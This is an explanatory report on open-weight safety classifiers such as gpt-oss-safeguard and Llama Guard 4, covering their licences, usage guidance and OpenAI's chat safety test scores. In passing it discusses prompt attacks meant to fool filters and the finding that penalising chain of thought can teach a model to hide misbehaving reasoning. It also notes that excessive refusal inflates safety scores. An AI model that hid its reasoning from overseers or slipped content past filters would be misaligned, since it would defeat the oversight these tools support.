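# Restricting open-weight safety models to safety uses, and the limits of such guidance

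## What open-weight safety models are and what their developers recommend

A safety model is an AI model that labels content as allowed or disallowed under a safety policy. Companies that run chatbots, forums and marketplaces use safety models as filters. Researchers also call them guard models or guardrail models. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper that introduces one, describes them as dedicated classifiers that check user prompts and model responses, before or after a model generates its answer. A general model, by contrast, converses with end users and does many kinds of tasks for them, from drafting letters to writing code.

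Some developers publish the weights of their safety models. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model without the developer's involvement. Developers who release safety models this way sometimes advise people to use them for safety work and a general model for everything else. The clearest example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI recommends it for safety uses, but its licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use it for any purpose.

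### Where safety models sit and what they take in

A service can use a safety model to check what a user has typed before a general model processes it, to check the general model's reply before the user sees it, or to check material that people have already posted. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) covers the last use and tests several models on social media posts under the content policy of Bluesky, a social network. In all three cases, the label goes to the service's own software or its moderators, and the person who wrote the content normally never sees the safety model's output. Much of OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss-safeguard depends on this.

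Safety models differ in how they get the policy they apply. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the post that announced the release, describes the traditional method. Staff collect thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content, label them under a policy, and train a classifier on the labels. The classifier never receives the policy, so it has to infer what counts as unsafe from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the policy changes, staff have to retrain the classifier.

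Meta's Llama Guard models also carry their policy inside them. *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes them as trained to return "safe" or "unsafe" for prompts and for responses, often with a tag for the category of harm. Llama Guard 4 applies its own list of harms by default, although an operator can override the list with other categories, as the experimenters did in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*

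A newer group of models takes the policy as an input. *LPG* (2026) defines the task formally. The model receives a piece of content x and a policy P = {p₁, …, p_K}, a list of K rules in ordinary language. It returns a verdict y, safe or unsafe, and, if the verdict is unsafe, the set P* of rules that the content breaks. Because P is an input, an operator can change the rules between requests without changing the weights.

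### How gpt-oss-safeguard reaches a label

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard belongs to this newer group. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning gpt-oss, a pair of general open-weight models released in August 2025. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights and behaviour. gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with about 117 billion and about 21 billion parameters, and the larger one fits on a single data-centre graphics card. According to an OpenAI help article, the fine-tuning did not change the architecture.

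The announcement gives less detail about how the open models were trained than about the training of Safety Reasoner, the internal tool whose approach they implement. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by giving it labelling tasks under written policies and rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. The open models were probably trained in a similar way.

Using gpt-oss-safeguard starts with a written policy. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, by OpenAI and ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools, an organisation that promotes open-source moderation software), recommends that the policy have four parts: an instruction, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the policy, and a few short borderline examples. Early testing suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words, though the model can give reasonable output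 with policies of around 10,000 tokens. The developer's software then sends the model two messages, one with the policy as an instruction and one with the content to be checked.

The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers with a label. Harmony, the message format OpenAI built for these models, puts the reasoning in a channel named "analysis" and the label in a channel named "final", so software can store the first and act on the second. The developer can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. The policy specifies the form of the label, which can be a single digit, a rule number, or a short record with a rationale.

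Take an invented example. An online marketplace writes this policy:

```
MEDICINES POLICY
Instruction: Return 1 and the rule number if a listing breaks a rule.
  Otherwise return 0. Add one sentence of explanation.
Definition: A prescription medicine is one that a pharmacy may supply
  only on a prescription.
Violates (1): M1. Selling prescription medicines.
              M2. Selling any medicine past its expiry date.
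Safe (0): Pill boxes, thermometers, bandages, vitamins in date.
Examples: "Ten amoxicillin capsules, £5" = 1, M1
          "Weekly pill box, new" = 0
```

A seller then posts: "Weekly pill box, hardly used, £6. Some of my dad's blood pressure tablets are still in it, you can have those for free." The pill box is on the safe list. The tablets are almost certainly prescription medicines, but the seller is giving them away, and rule M1 covers only selling. A chain of thought for this listing might be that the pill box is fine, the tablets fall under the definition, and they change hands as part of a paid transaction. The label would then be "1, M1", with a sentence explaining that the sale includes prescription tablets. A different run could plausibly end at 0, on the ground that a gift is not a sale.

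The marketplace can read the reasoning, see which word caused the trouble, and rewrite M1 as "selling or giving away" without retraining anything. Small differences in wording matter just as much in a sample policy on teenagers' safety in the ROOST and OpenAI guide. The policy allows the question "Where can I buy Benadryl?" but not the same question with "to try the challenge" added, because those words refer to a dangerous dare involving that allergy medicine.

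The fine-tuning appears to have improved the models' performance at this kind of work. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) reports an internal test in which a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its labels were right under every policy. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the gpt-oss models they were made from. The gap was narrower on ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, where the safeguard models had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%, compared with 76.7% and 75.9% for the original models. F1 combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

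These figures come from the developer, as do the labels in the larger comparison, but they give some support to the advice to use the safety model for safety work. They are not evidence about whether to avoid it for other work. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the models are slow and costly to run on all the content of a large platform.

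### The same weights answer ordinary questions

Fine-tuning of this kind adjusts a model that can already converse, and the model keeps most of what it learned before. According to OpenAI's help article, gpt-oss-safeguard uses the same chat template as gpt-oss. A chat template is the fixed pattern that turns a conversation into the text a model processes. This template does not require a policy, so if a developer sends a plain question without one, the model will still reply.

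OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss illustrates the format with the question "What is 2 + 2?" The analysis channel contains a brief remark that this is simple arithmetic, and the final channel contains the answer. A request to gpt-oss-safeguard has the same structure. The Hugging Face download page for the larger model includes sample code that asks it "What is the capital of France?" with no policy attached. The code looks like a stock snippet, so it is probably weak evidence of what OpenAI wants. OpenAI's own testing is stronger evidence that the safety models can answer general questions, since they did about as well as gpt-oss on exam questions in 14 languages.

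Not every safety model can also be used as a chatbot. The model in *GLiGuard* is a compact encoder, a network that labels a text in a single pass and cannot write text, so advice against using it as a chatbot is unnecessary. gpt-oss-safeguard can follow any policy and explain its decisions in prose, which requires the same general ability to process instructions and write text that a chatbot needs.

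Some developers may also have a practical reason to use one model for both general and safety work. The published weights of gpt-oss-120b take up 60.8 GiB, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and OpenAI designed the model to fit on a GPU with 80 GB of memory. A small company with one such GPU cannot load both gpt-oss-120b and its safety version. It would have to add a second GPU, choose a smaller model, or use a single model in both roles. It is unclear how many developers face this choice, but it gives those who do an ordinary engineering reason to depart from the advice.

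If a company did so, OpenAI would probably not know. OpenAI does not receive the data that people send to copies on their own machines, and it does not offer gpt-oss-safeguard in ChatGPT or through its API, the interface by which developers' software calls models on OpenAI's servers. Even if OpenAI learned of a use it disliked, it could do little about it. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it cannot add safeguards or revoke access once the weights are released.

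### What OpenAI recommends, and on what grounds

Developers usually put this kind of advice in a model card, the document they publish with a model to describe its purpose, tests and limitations. OpenAI calls the gpt-oss document a model card rather than a "system card", its term for the equivalent document for its hosted products, because other people will build the systems that run the open models and make their own safety decisions.

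OpenAI words its recommendation for gpt-oss-safeguard differently across several documents. On the Hugging Face page, which serves as the model card, it writes that the models "are intended for safety use cases" and recommends gpt-oss for other applications. In the help article, it gives chat and agents (systems in which a model carries out tasks with software tools) as examples of those other applications. In the technical report, it recommends using the models to classify content against a policy, "and not as the core functionality with which end users interact".

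The technical report and the model card differ slightly in which uses they advise against. If a company runs the model overnight to summarise its own files, no end user interacts with it, so the technical report's specific warning does not apply. But summarising is not a safety use, so the model card recommends gpt-oss instead. OpenAI also uses the word "safety" loosely. Its announcement suggests that a gaming forum might use the models to find posts about cheating, and adds that they can label content for purposes beyond safety policies. OpenAI probably means to recommend the models for labelling under a written policy, whatever its subject, and gpt-oss for anything else.

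OpenAI's guidance is mild throughout. It uses no stronger words than "intended" and "recommend" about which tasks the models should be used for. The strictest sentence on the Hugging Face page says developers "should only" use the models with the harmony format, because they will not work correctly otherwise.

OpenAI states one reason in the technical report: "the original gpt-oss models are better for those applications". It does not say there how they are better. A possible explanation is that OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web, run code and call a developer's functions, then trained gpt-oss-safeguard further for a single narrow task, which may have weakened some of the broader skills. In OpenAI's chat tests, the safety models are close to gpt-oss on many measures and behind it on some.

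In its technical report, OpenAI argues that two properties matter less for gpt-oss-safeguard than for a chatbot, because it does not recommend the models for end users and the recommended uses are "internal only". One is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The other is the instruction hierarchy, the rule that system instructions outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's. OpenAI presents their lower importance as a consequence of its advice, not a reason to follow it. A reader could still infer such a reason, since a developer who cared less about a property may have left it weaker. However, OpenAI did train the hierarchy into the models and test both properties.

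The phrase "internal only" is also a problem, because a safety model inside a company's systems still processes text from strangers, some of whom want to get prohibited material past the filter. The policy is in a system or developer message and the stranger's text is in a user message, so the instruction hierarchy is meant to settle the conflict when someone uses that text to try to influence the filter. A successful attack on a chatbot can produce harmful text, while one on a filter produces a wrong label. It is therefore reasonable to say that refusing harmful requests matters less in a filter, but it is harder to accept that the instruction hierarchy also matters less.

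The last reason for the restriction is the model's chain of thought. OpenAI writes on the Hugging Face page that the raw reasoning is for developers and safety practitioners, and is not intended for general users or for uses outside safety contexts. The technical report explains that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that reflects neither OpenAI's safety policies nor the policy the developer supplied. OpenAI deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because, according to the gpt-oss model card, its researchers had found that penalising a model's chain of thought during training could teach the model to hide its thinking and keep misbehaving.

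But the same passage of the gpt-oss card contains the same warning about gpt-oss, the model that OpenAI recommends for chat. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for developers, repeats the warning and adds that the reasoning may disclose the developer's instructions. It recommends withholding the raw text from users and, if they are shown any reasoning, showing a summary that another model has screened for harmful content. A developer who built a chatbot on gpt-oss-safeguard could do the same, since both families separate reasoning from answer. The warning is therefore a good reason to hide the chain of thought, but it gives little reason to choose one model over the other for conversation.

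OpenAI does not cite danger as a reason for its recommendation. Before releasing gpt-oss, it estimated how much harm someone could do with the model after malicious fine-tuning. It judged that the estimate also applied to gpt-oss-safeguard, because the further training used no additional biology or cybersecurity data. OpenAI also reports testing the safeguard models in chat because someone might use open models that way. The recommendation is closer to advice about which of two models suits a job. So far, the case for it consists of an unexplained claim of better performance and two considerations that are weaker than they first seem.

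The advice is at least easy to follow for a developer who needs only a chatbot. The gpt-oss models are free and have the same sizes, licence and template as the safety models, so switching may take little more than changing a model's name in the code. Most such developers therefore have little reason to disregard the recommendation, even if nobody enforces it.

### Guidance, restrictions and technical limits

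People often use "restricting" a model to safety uses to mean different things. OpenAI's usage guidance on choosing between gpt-oss-safeguard and gpt-oss is advice, with no stated penalty for ignoring it. A developer who disagrees can still build a chatbot with gpt-oss-safeguard without breaking any promise.

A use restriction is a term in a licence or policy that forbids certain uses or makes permission depend on avoiding them. For example, a licence might grant rights to a safety model only for content moderation. An acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids, might also be a use restriction if the licence incorporates it or users otherwise agree to it. A prohibited use can be a breach for which the developer may have a legal remedy, but to pursue it the developer has to learn of the breach, identify who is responsible and persuade a court that the term binds them.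 OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0 with a gpt-oss usage policy, so a reader has to check both documents, not just the model card, to learn which uses OpenAI forbids.

Technical and access limits restrict what a person can do. The compact encoder in *GLiGuard* is technically limited because its design gives it no way to hold a conversation. Hosted access limits people by keeping the model on servers run by the developer or another company, which can monitor requests and withdraw the service. Customers of OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, send content and receive classifications but never hold the weights. Once people have the weights, a technical limit is only as strong as its tamper resistance, the degree to which it survives later changes to those weights.

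A single release can combine these measures, and they can be inconsistent with each other. For gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI recommends one kind of use, but the Apache licence permits every kind, and the model is capable of many of them.

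## What model cards, usage policies and licences say about permitted use

Developers usually have to read an open-weight safety model's model card, licence and any usage policy to find out how they may use it. Klyman notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) that model cards can list out-of-scope uses but are not legally binding.

Neither OpenAI nor Meta requires users to limit its safety model to safety work, although Meta's terms for Llama Guard 4 are much stricter than OpenAI's for gpt-oss-safeguard.

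### The gpt-oss usage policy beside Apache 2.0

As of August 2026, the page from which most people would download OpenAI's safety model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, did not mention a usage policy. It named only the Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI recommended there as "ideal for experimentation, customization, and commercial deployment". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) says that both Apache 2.0 and the company's gpt-oss usage policy apply. OpenAI's help article goes slightly further and describes the rights under Apache 2.0 as "subject to" the policy.

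OpenAI's *USAGE POLICY* is two sentences long. The first says that OpenAI wants people to use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically, with as much control as possible over how they do so. The second says that by using the model, the user agrees to comply with all applicable law. The policy doesn't list forbidden uses, mention classification or chat, or set a penalty. The user therefore commits only to obeying laws that already apply to them. The copy that OpenAI publishes with gpt-oss-20b, one of its general models, names only that model, but the technical report extends the policy to gpt-oss-safeguard.

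Apache 2.0 is longer, but it does not limit the purpose of use either. In the text published by SPDX, a project that catalogues software licences (*Apache License 2.0*, 2004), Section 2 grants everyone a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable copyright licence to copy the work, build on it and distribute it. Section 3 grants patent rights to make, use and sell the work, which end if the user sues someone claiming that it infringes a patent. Section 4 requires anyone who passes the work on, for any purpose, to include the licence, mark the files they have changed, and keep the existing copyright and attribution notices.

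If a company builds a homework helper for adults on gpt-oss-safeguard, it goes against the recommendation in OpenAI's model card, because the pupils are end users and homework is not a safety task. But if the service is lawful, the company still complies with both the usage policy and the licence. Section 7 of Apache 2.0 makes each user "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" the work, so the model card's recommendation is in effect advice.

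OpenAI could not turn this advice into a condition by putting it in the NOTICE file, a text file that can accompany an Apache-licensed work. Under section 4 of the licence, that file's contents are for information only and do not modify the licence. The same section does let a company that fine-tunes gpt-oss-safeguard set different terms for its own modifications. The company could release a version for schools and allow people to use its changes only for content moderation, but anyone could still use OpenAI's original without that restriction.

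It is unclear how a usage policy fits with a permissive licence. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that the broad grant in Apache 2.0 leaves no room for limits on use and often overrides a separate policy. They rely on the grant in section 2 and the complete list of redistribution conditions in section 4. They also cite section 9 as showing that users need not accept the licence, but this looks like a mistake, since that section concerns people who offer warranties when they redistribute the work. The other two sections support the argument without it. The legal question of which document would prevail in court hardly affects the choice between safety work and chat, because neither the policy nor the licence distinguishes between them.

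OpenAI could have written a licence that allowed only safety work, but that licence would not have counted as open source. Chae and colleagues explain that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not accept licences that discriminate against fields of endeavour. They add that the European Union's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they use a free and open-source licence and the model does not pose systemic risk. A developer who restricted use could lose that exemption, although it is unclear whether a safety model would count as general-purpose.

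### Llama Guard 4 and Meta's conditions

Meta attaches many more conditions to Llama Guard 4. To get the weights from Hugging Face, a visitor has to log in, give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation, and accept the Llama 4 Community License, which took effect on 5 April 2025. The licence, on the same page as the model card *Llama Guard 4 12B*, requires users to follow the law and Meta's acceptable use policy, which it makes part of the agreement. If a user breaches any term, Meta may end the agreement, and the user then has to delete the model and stop using it. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission from Meta.

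Yet Meta's card is less restrictive than OpenAI's about which tasks the model should be used for. Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as a classifier for text and images, designed to work alongside a generative model by filtering its inputs, its outputs or both. Meta does not advise against other uses or suggest a different model for them. The closest it comes is warning that attacks hidden in a prompt could "bypass or alter its intended use", which is about outsiders manipulating the filter. The Hugging Face page also has a box, probably added automatically by the site, that invites visitors to start chatting with Llama Guard 4. This invitation does not help convey that the model is a filter.

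Meta gives stricter instructions about format. Its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* sets out a fixed template for the prompt and the answer. OpenAI is similarly firm about its harmony format. Both sets of instructions concern what makes the model work properly, so a developer who ignores them gets worse results but does not break the licence.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* mostly prohibits harmful conduct. According to the summary by Chae and colleagues, it covers infringement and other harm, illegal acts, deception, failures to disclose and some interactions with third-party tools. Nothing in that summary or in the licence suggests that a developer would be in breach for building a harmless chatbot on Llama Guard 4, though it would probably be a poor product.

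One limit in the policy could keep people from using the model for safety. Meta withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. Meta confirms this in its FAQ and adds that customers in the EU may still use a product that a company from elsewhere has built on such a model. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal and has the same licence, so the limit probably applies to it. If so, a German forum may not run Llama Guard 4 as a filter on its own servers, even though an American company may use it for any lawful purpose the policy does not forbid.

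Researchers often train a small classifier on the labels that a larger safety model produces. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts for this purpose. The Llama 4 licence would also require anyone who did the same with Llama Guard 4 and released the result to begin the new model's name with "Llama". Apache 2.0 has no such rule about outputs.

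The terms can also change with the supplier. NVIDIA offers Llama Guard 4 on its own servers. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists the company's own trial terms for the service and community licence for the model, with Meta's licence as additional information. It gives the use case as safety classification in applications built on language models. The table compares the three sets of terms.

| Model and supplier | Intended use | Force of the wording | Licence | Separate policy or terms |
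|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, from OpenAI (card as of August 2026) | Classifying text under a policy that the developer supplies | Recommendation to use gpt-oss for other applications | Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss usage policy: obey applicable law |
| Llama Guard 4, from Meta (card as of June 2026) | Classifying prompts and responses as safe or unsafe | Description, with no advice against other uses | Llama 4 Community License, which Meta can end for a breach | Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy, which forms part of the licence |
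| Llama Guard 4, on NVIDIA's servers | Filtering inputs and outputs in applications built on language models | Description of intended users and use | NVIDIA Community Model License, with Meta's licence as additional information | NVIDIA API Trial Terms of Service |

### Licences for other safety models

IBM releases Granite Guardian under Apache 2.0, according to da Cruz Filho and colleagues. Like OpenAI's licence, this lets users decide what to use the model for.

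Google built ShieldGemma on Gemma, its family of open-weight general models. Chae and colleagues list Gemma's Prohibited Use Policy as part of Google's terms of use, and say that violating it leads to restricted usage. Elsewhere in the paper they class it as a standalone policy, which would tie it less closely to the licence. Google also hosts a copy of the *Apache License 2.0* among its Gemma pages, so the terms may differ between Gemma releases. A company that uses ShieldGemma should check which terms came with its version.

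Alibaba releases most models in its Qwen family, which includes the safety model Qwen3Guard, under Apache 2.0. It has also published a usage policy on its website, but the model cards do not refer to it. Chae and colleagues report that the policy covers high-risk uses, abuse of the platform and the protection of minors, and that possible responses to violations include warnings and removal. These responses make sense for a hosted service, but it is harder to see how Alibaba would remove a copy that someone runs on their own machine. NVIDIA has its own open model licence for its releases, which Chae and colleagues count as permissive, alongside Apache 2.0 and MIT.

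None of the policies that Chae and colleagues compare appears to confine a model to one kind of task. They mostly forbid harmful, illegal or deceptive conduct, and some also forbid use in particular fields, as DeepSeek's licence does for military use. A licence like Meta's would give OpenAI a way to act against people who use gpt-oss-safeguard for fraud, but not against people who use it as an ordinary chatbot. To prohibit chatbot use, OpenAI would have to write a new kind of restriction.

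### How common these documents are

Chae and colleagues also measured how often developers provide such documents. They took the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and searched each model's documentation for safety-related words, an acceptable use policy and a licence.

| Document or feature | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
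| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Permissive licences covered 307 of the models (61.4%), and Apache 2.0 alone covered 223. So OpenAI's combination of a model card and a permissive licence is common among popular open-weight models.

The 21.2% figure for acceptable use policies is low partly because of how the researchers counted. They left out Qwen's policy because Alibaba does not refer to it in its cards or licences. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would nearly double the share, to about 40%. The researchers also seem to have counted OpenAI's gpt-oss models as having no policy, since every model they counted as having one had either a custom licence or Gemma's terms. The 21.2% is best read as the share of models whose users would learn of a policy from the documents that come with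 the download. That is arguably the more useful number, because few people will look for a policy that those documents don't mention.

The figure for safety-specific fields is less informative. It appears to rest on a list of keywords that Chae and colleagues drew from a risk profile by NIST, the American standards agency. They sorted the keywords into 12 categories and searched each card for them. The most common category was information security, with 288 models, followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, with 256. But the lists for both categories include the word "capabilities", which developers often use to describe what a model is good at. Other keywords include "environment", "availability" and "synthetic". If a developer praised a model's coding capabilities and explained how to set up a Python environment, the card would count in three categories even if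 it mentioned no risks.

Counting keywords in a model card cannot detect usage guidance, let alone measure how clear or strict it is, as the cards for two safety models show. Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 is full of keywords such as "violent", "weapons" and "privacy" because Meta lists the kinds of content that the model detects. These keywords don't describe the risks of using the model itself. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss-safeguard seems to contain only one keyword, "exposure", which is on the list for intellectual property but appears where OpenAI says that the model's raw reasoning is not meant for general users. The two sentences in which OpenAI recommends the model for safety and gpt-oss for everything else contain no keywords.

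Chae and colleagues found that the number of keywords depended much more on the developer than on a model's popularity. Meta and Google used many, and Qwen models had few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Some of the difference between developers may reflect the length of their cards. The researchers studied foundation models in general and did not examine whether people read the cards or follow them. They leave the effect of such documents on misuse to future work.

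Their criticism of what the cards contain is more persuasive than the keyword counts. They complain that developers often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how they tested it or when it fails. They propose a standard safety card with separate sections for intended and discouraged uses, and a revised Apache 2.0 licence with an acceptable use policy attached as an exhibit. OpenAI could fill in both sections for gpt-oss-safeguard with sentences it has already written. Putting "safety use cases" into the exhibit would be harder, because OpenAI would have to define what the phrase covers.

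### What counts as a safety use

OpenAI does not define the phrase on its model card, but its help article lists some suitable jobs: filtering the inputs and outputs of language models, labelling online content, and labelling or reviewing stored content in batches. A developer could apply these methods to almost any subject.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI gives the example of a product review site looking for reviews that seem fake, which is close to consumer protection because fake reviews mislead shoppers. OpenAI also presents the model as suitable for labelling beyond safety policies, which leaves few limits on its use. A recruiter, for example, could supply a list of job requirements and ask the model to sort applications into "interview" and "reject". This has the same structure as content moderation, with a written policy, a text and a label. Few people would call it a safety use,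 and an applicant could lose the chance of a job because of a wrong label. Tests of how well the model finds toxic messages are little help in judging whether it would sort applications accurately or fairly.

OpenAI probably did not mean to recommend gpt-oss-safeguard for every safety use. For example, a social network might build an assistant that explains to users why the network removed their posts and answers their objections. This is safety work, so it seems to fit the model card, but it also involves conversing with end users, which OpenAI advises against in the technical report. The network would have to guess which statement mattered more. It might be sensible to have gpt-oss-safeguard decide on the post and a general model explain the decision.

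Other developers use "safety" just as broadly. Llama Guard 4's default categories include violent crime and child sexual exploitation, but also defamation, intellectual property and specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Meta says developers can rewrite the category descriptions to suit their own purposes. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues included leaks of confidential corporate information among their safety categories, although they note that no public standard covers such leaks. By that definition, software that stops employees from sharing an internal memo is a safety tool. They also could not compare several guard models directly because the models' lists of hazards differed too much.

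This flexibility matters most when the person who writes the policy wants to suppress legitimate speech. Here is an invented policy that a government ministry might write:

```
PUBLIC ORDER POLICY
Return 1 if a post does any of the following. Otherwise return 0.
  P1. Criticises the head of state.
  P2. Gives the time or place of a protest.
  P3. Reports an arrest that the ministry has not announced.
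```

This policy has the same form as one for a marketplace or a teenagers' forum, and applying it is the kind of work OpenAI trained the model to do. OpenAI's announcement leaves the choice of policy to the developer and describes no check on its contents. The model might apply some of these rules badly or refuse to apply them, but the recommendation to use it for content labelling would not stop a ministry from trying.

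OpenAI's usage policy would not help much either. It uses the word "democratically" only to describe OpenAI's aims, while users commit to obeying applicable law. In a country that requires platforms to delete criticism of the government, a platform that used the ministry's policy would meet that commitment, and refusing to use it might be a breach.

A longer list of forbidden uses could include censorship, but its author would then have to distinguish censorship from moderation. Llama Guard 4's elections category shows how hard this is. By default it covers factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, such as the wrong date for a vote, which most people would want a platform to catch. An operator could hide reports of fraud by changing the description to "false claims about the government's conduct of the election". This would not require changing the weights, and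 both versions would look like a safety use to someone who saw only the category's name.

OpenAI's recommendation is a poor guide to harm. The ministry could follow it closely and still do a great deal of damage. A student who asks gpt-oss-safeguard for the capital of France goes against the recommendation without harming anyone. None of this is evidence that a government has used gpt-oss-safeguard or Llama Guard 4 to censor people.

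The phrase "safety use cases" would also be hard to turn into a fair rule. Chae and colleagues, drawing on Klyman's work, write that a developer can justify restrictions on conduct only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A licence that allowed only safety uses would probably fail to meet most of these conditions. The recruiter could not predict whether it allowed sorting applications, and society does not broadly agree that chatting with a safety model is wrong.

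The vagueness matters less in a recommendation, since a developer who misreads it has not broken any rule. OpenAI could still make its advice clearer by describing the task instead of the goal. It could recommend using gpt-oss-safeguard to label text under a written policy and sending the results to software or staff, not to the public. That wording would make clear whether the advice covers the assistant that explains removed posts. The recruiter would also know that sorting applications is at least the kind of task the model was trained for, but not whether the model does it well enough to decide who gets an interview.

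## OpenAI's tests of its safety models as chatbots

OpenAI advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard for chat, but anyone can use an open model that way, so it tested whether the models met its safety standards as chatbots. It gave each safety model the safety tests it had used for gpt-oss, and *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), its technical report on the release, lists the scores side by side. The report does not define the standards or give a score that would fail to meet them.

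The scores are the closest thing OpenAI offers to evidence for its claim that gpt-oss is better for chat.

### Labelling text under a policy

In OpenAI's multi-policy test, a model earns a point only if it labels a text correctly under every policy. The larger safety model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Both safety models beat gpt-5-thinking, one of OpenAI's hosted models, which scored 43.2%. OpenAI found this surprising because its open models are small. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, scored highest, at 52.2%.

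A model can score below half and still get most labels right, because it earns a point only when it labels a text correctly under every policy. If it is right under any one policy with probability q, and its mistakes are independent, it earns the point with probability q^K, where K is the number of policies. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. If it used five, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy, and gpt-oss-120b's 32.5% to about 80%. An operator who checks one rule at a time should therefore expect a smaller benefit than 14 points. ROOST and OpenAI also say in their user guide that each extra policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy.

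The gaps are also smaller on public datasets. On a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, both safety models had an F1 score of 82.9%, ahead of gpt-oss-120b (80.4%), gpt-5-thinking (79.8%) and gpt-oss-20b (78.7%). On ToxicChat, they beat the gpt-oss models they are based on by 2.6 and 4.0 points but scored slightly below gpt-5-thinking (81.0%) and Safety Reasoner (81.3%).

Even for labelling, a dedicated classifier can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, though OpenAI publishes no scores for that comparison. OpenAI mentions classifiers trained on tens of thousands of examples in its technical report, but suggests in its user guide that thousands will probably be enough. A platform with stable rules and a large archive of labelled posts may prefer a dedicated classifier to either gpt-oss or gpt-oss-safeguard.

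### Requests for disallowed content

The first chat tests consist of requests for things OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or illicit advice. Another language model judges whether each reply breaks the policies. The metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that don't break them, so a score of 0.900 means that 10% of replies were judged unsafe.

OpenAI concedes that its older set of requests has become too easy to be useful. All four models scored at least 0.947 in every category. The larger safety model had the largest drop, from 1.000 to 0.970 on sexually exploitative content.

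The newer set, Production Benchmarks, is harder. OpenAI describes it in the GPT-5 card as conversations in several languages, with many rounds of prompt and reply. OpenAI explains in the later GPT-5.4 Thinking card that it built the set around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

| Category (unsafe replies per 1,000) | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
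|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 105 | 128 | 99 | 132 |
| Personal data | 112 | 75 | 79 | 94 |
| Threatening harassment | 168 | 233 | 181 | 222 |
| Illicit sexual content | 81 | 75 | 148 | 82 |
| Sexual content about minors | 33 | 55 | 134 | 33 |
| Extremism | 68 | 77 | 49 | 79 |
| Threatening hate | 102 | 172 | 171 | 203 |
| Illicit, non-violent | 308 | 326 | 344 | 415 |
| Illicit, violent | 183 | 208 | 256 | 343 |
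| Self-harm, intent | 50 | 136 | 107 | 165 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 90 | 169 | 101 | 140 |

Each safety model did worse than its gpt-oss counterpart in nine of the eleven categories. Averaged equally across categories, unsafe replies rose from 118 to 150 per 1,000 for the larger pair and from 152 to 173 for the smaller. If the further training had made no difference and each of the 22 comparisons were a coin toss, at least 18 would go the same way only about once in 230 tries. The comparisons are not fully independent, since both sizes were probably tested on the same conversations, but the worse results look like more than chance.

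In the illicit and violent category, gpt-oss-20b scored 0.744 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 0.657. At those rates, 1,000 such conversations would produce 256 unsafe replies from gpt-oss-20b and 343 from gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an increase of about a third. The larger safety model's worst loss was on self-harm intent, where the share of unsafe replies rose from 5.0% to 13.6%. OpenAI describes the losses on this set as "minor degradations", which seems too mild for these two. The extra unsafe replies would be much rarer in ordinary use, because most people don't make such requests and OpenAI chose difficult ones for the test.

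Some scores also improved. The smaller safety model gave unsafe replies to 3.3% of the requests for sexual content about minors, compared with 13.4% for gpt-oss-20b. However, a high score can reflect either good judgment or excessive caution. A model that refused everything would score 1.000, as would one that answered every message with the label "0". OpenAI does not report how often the safety models refuse harmless requests.

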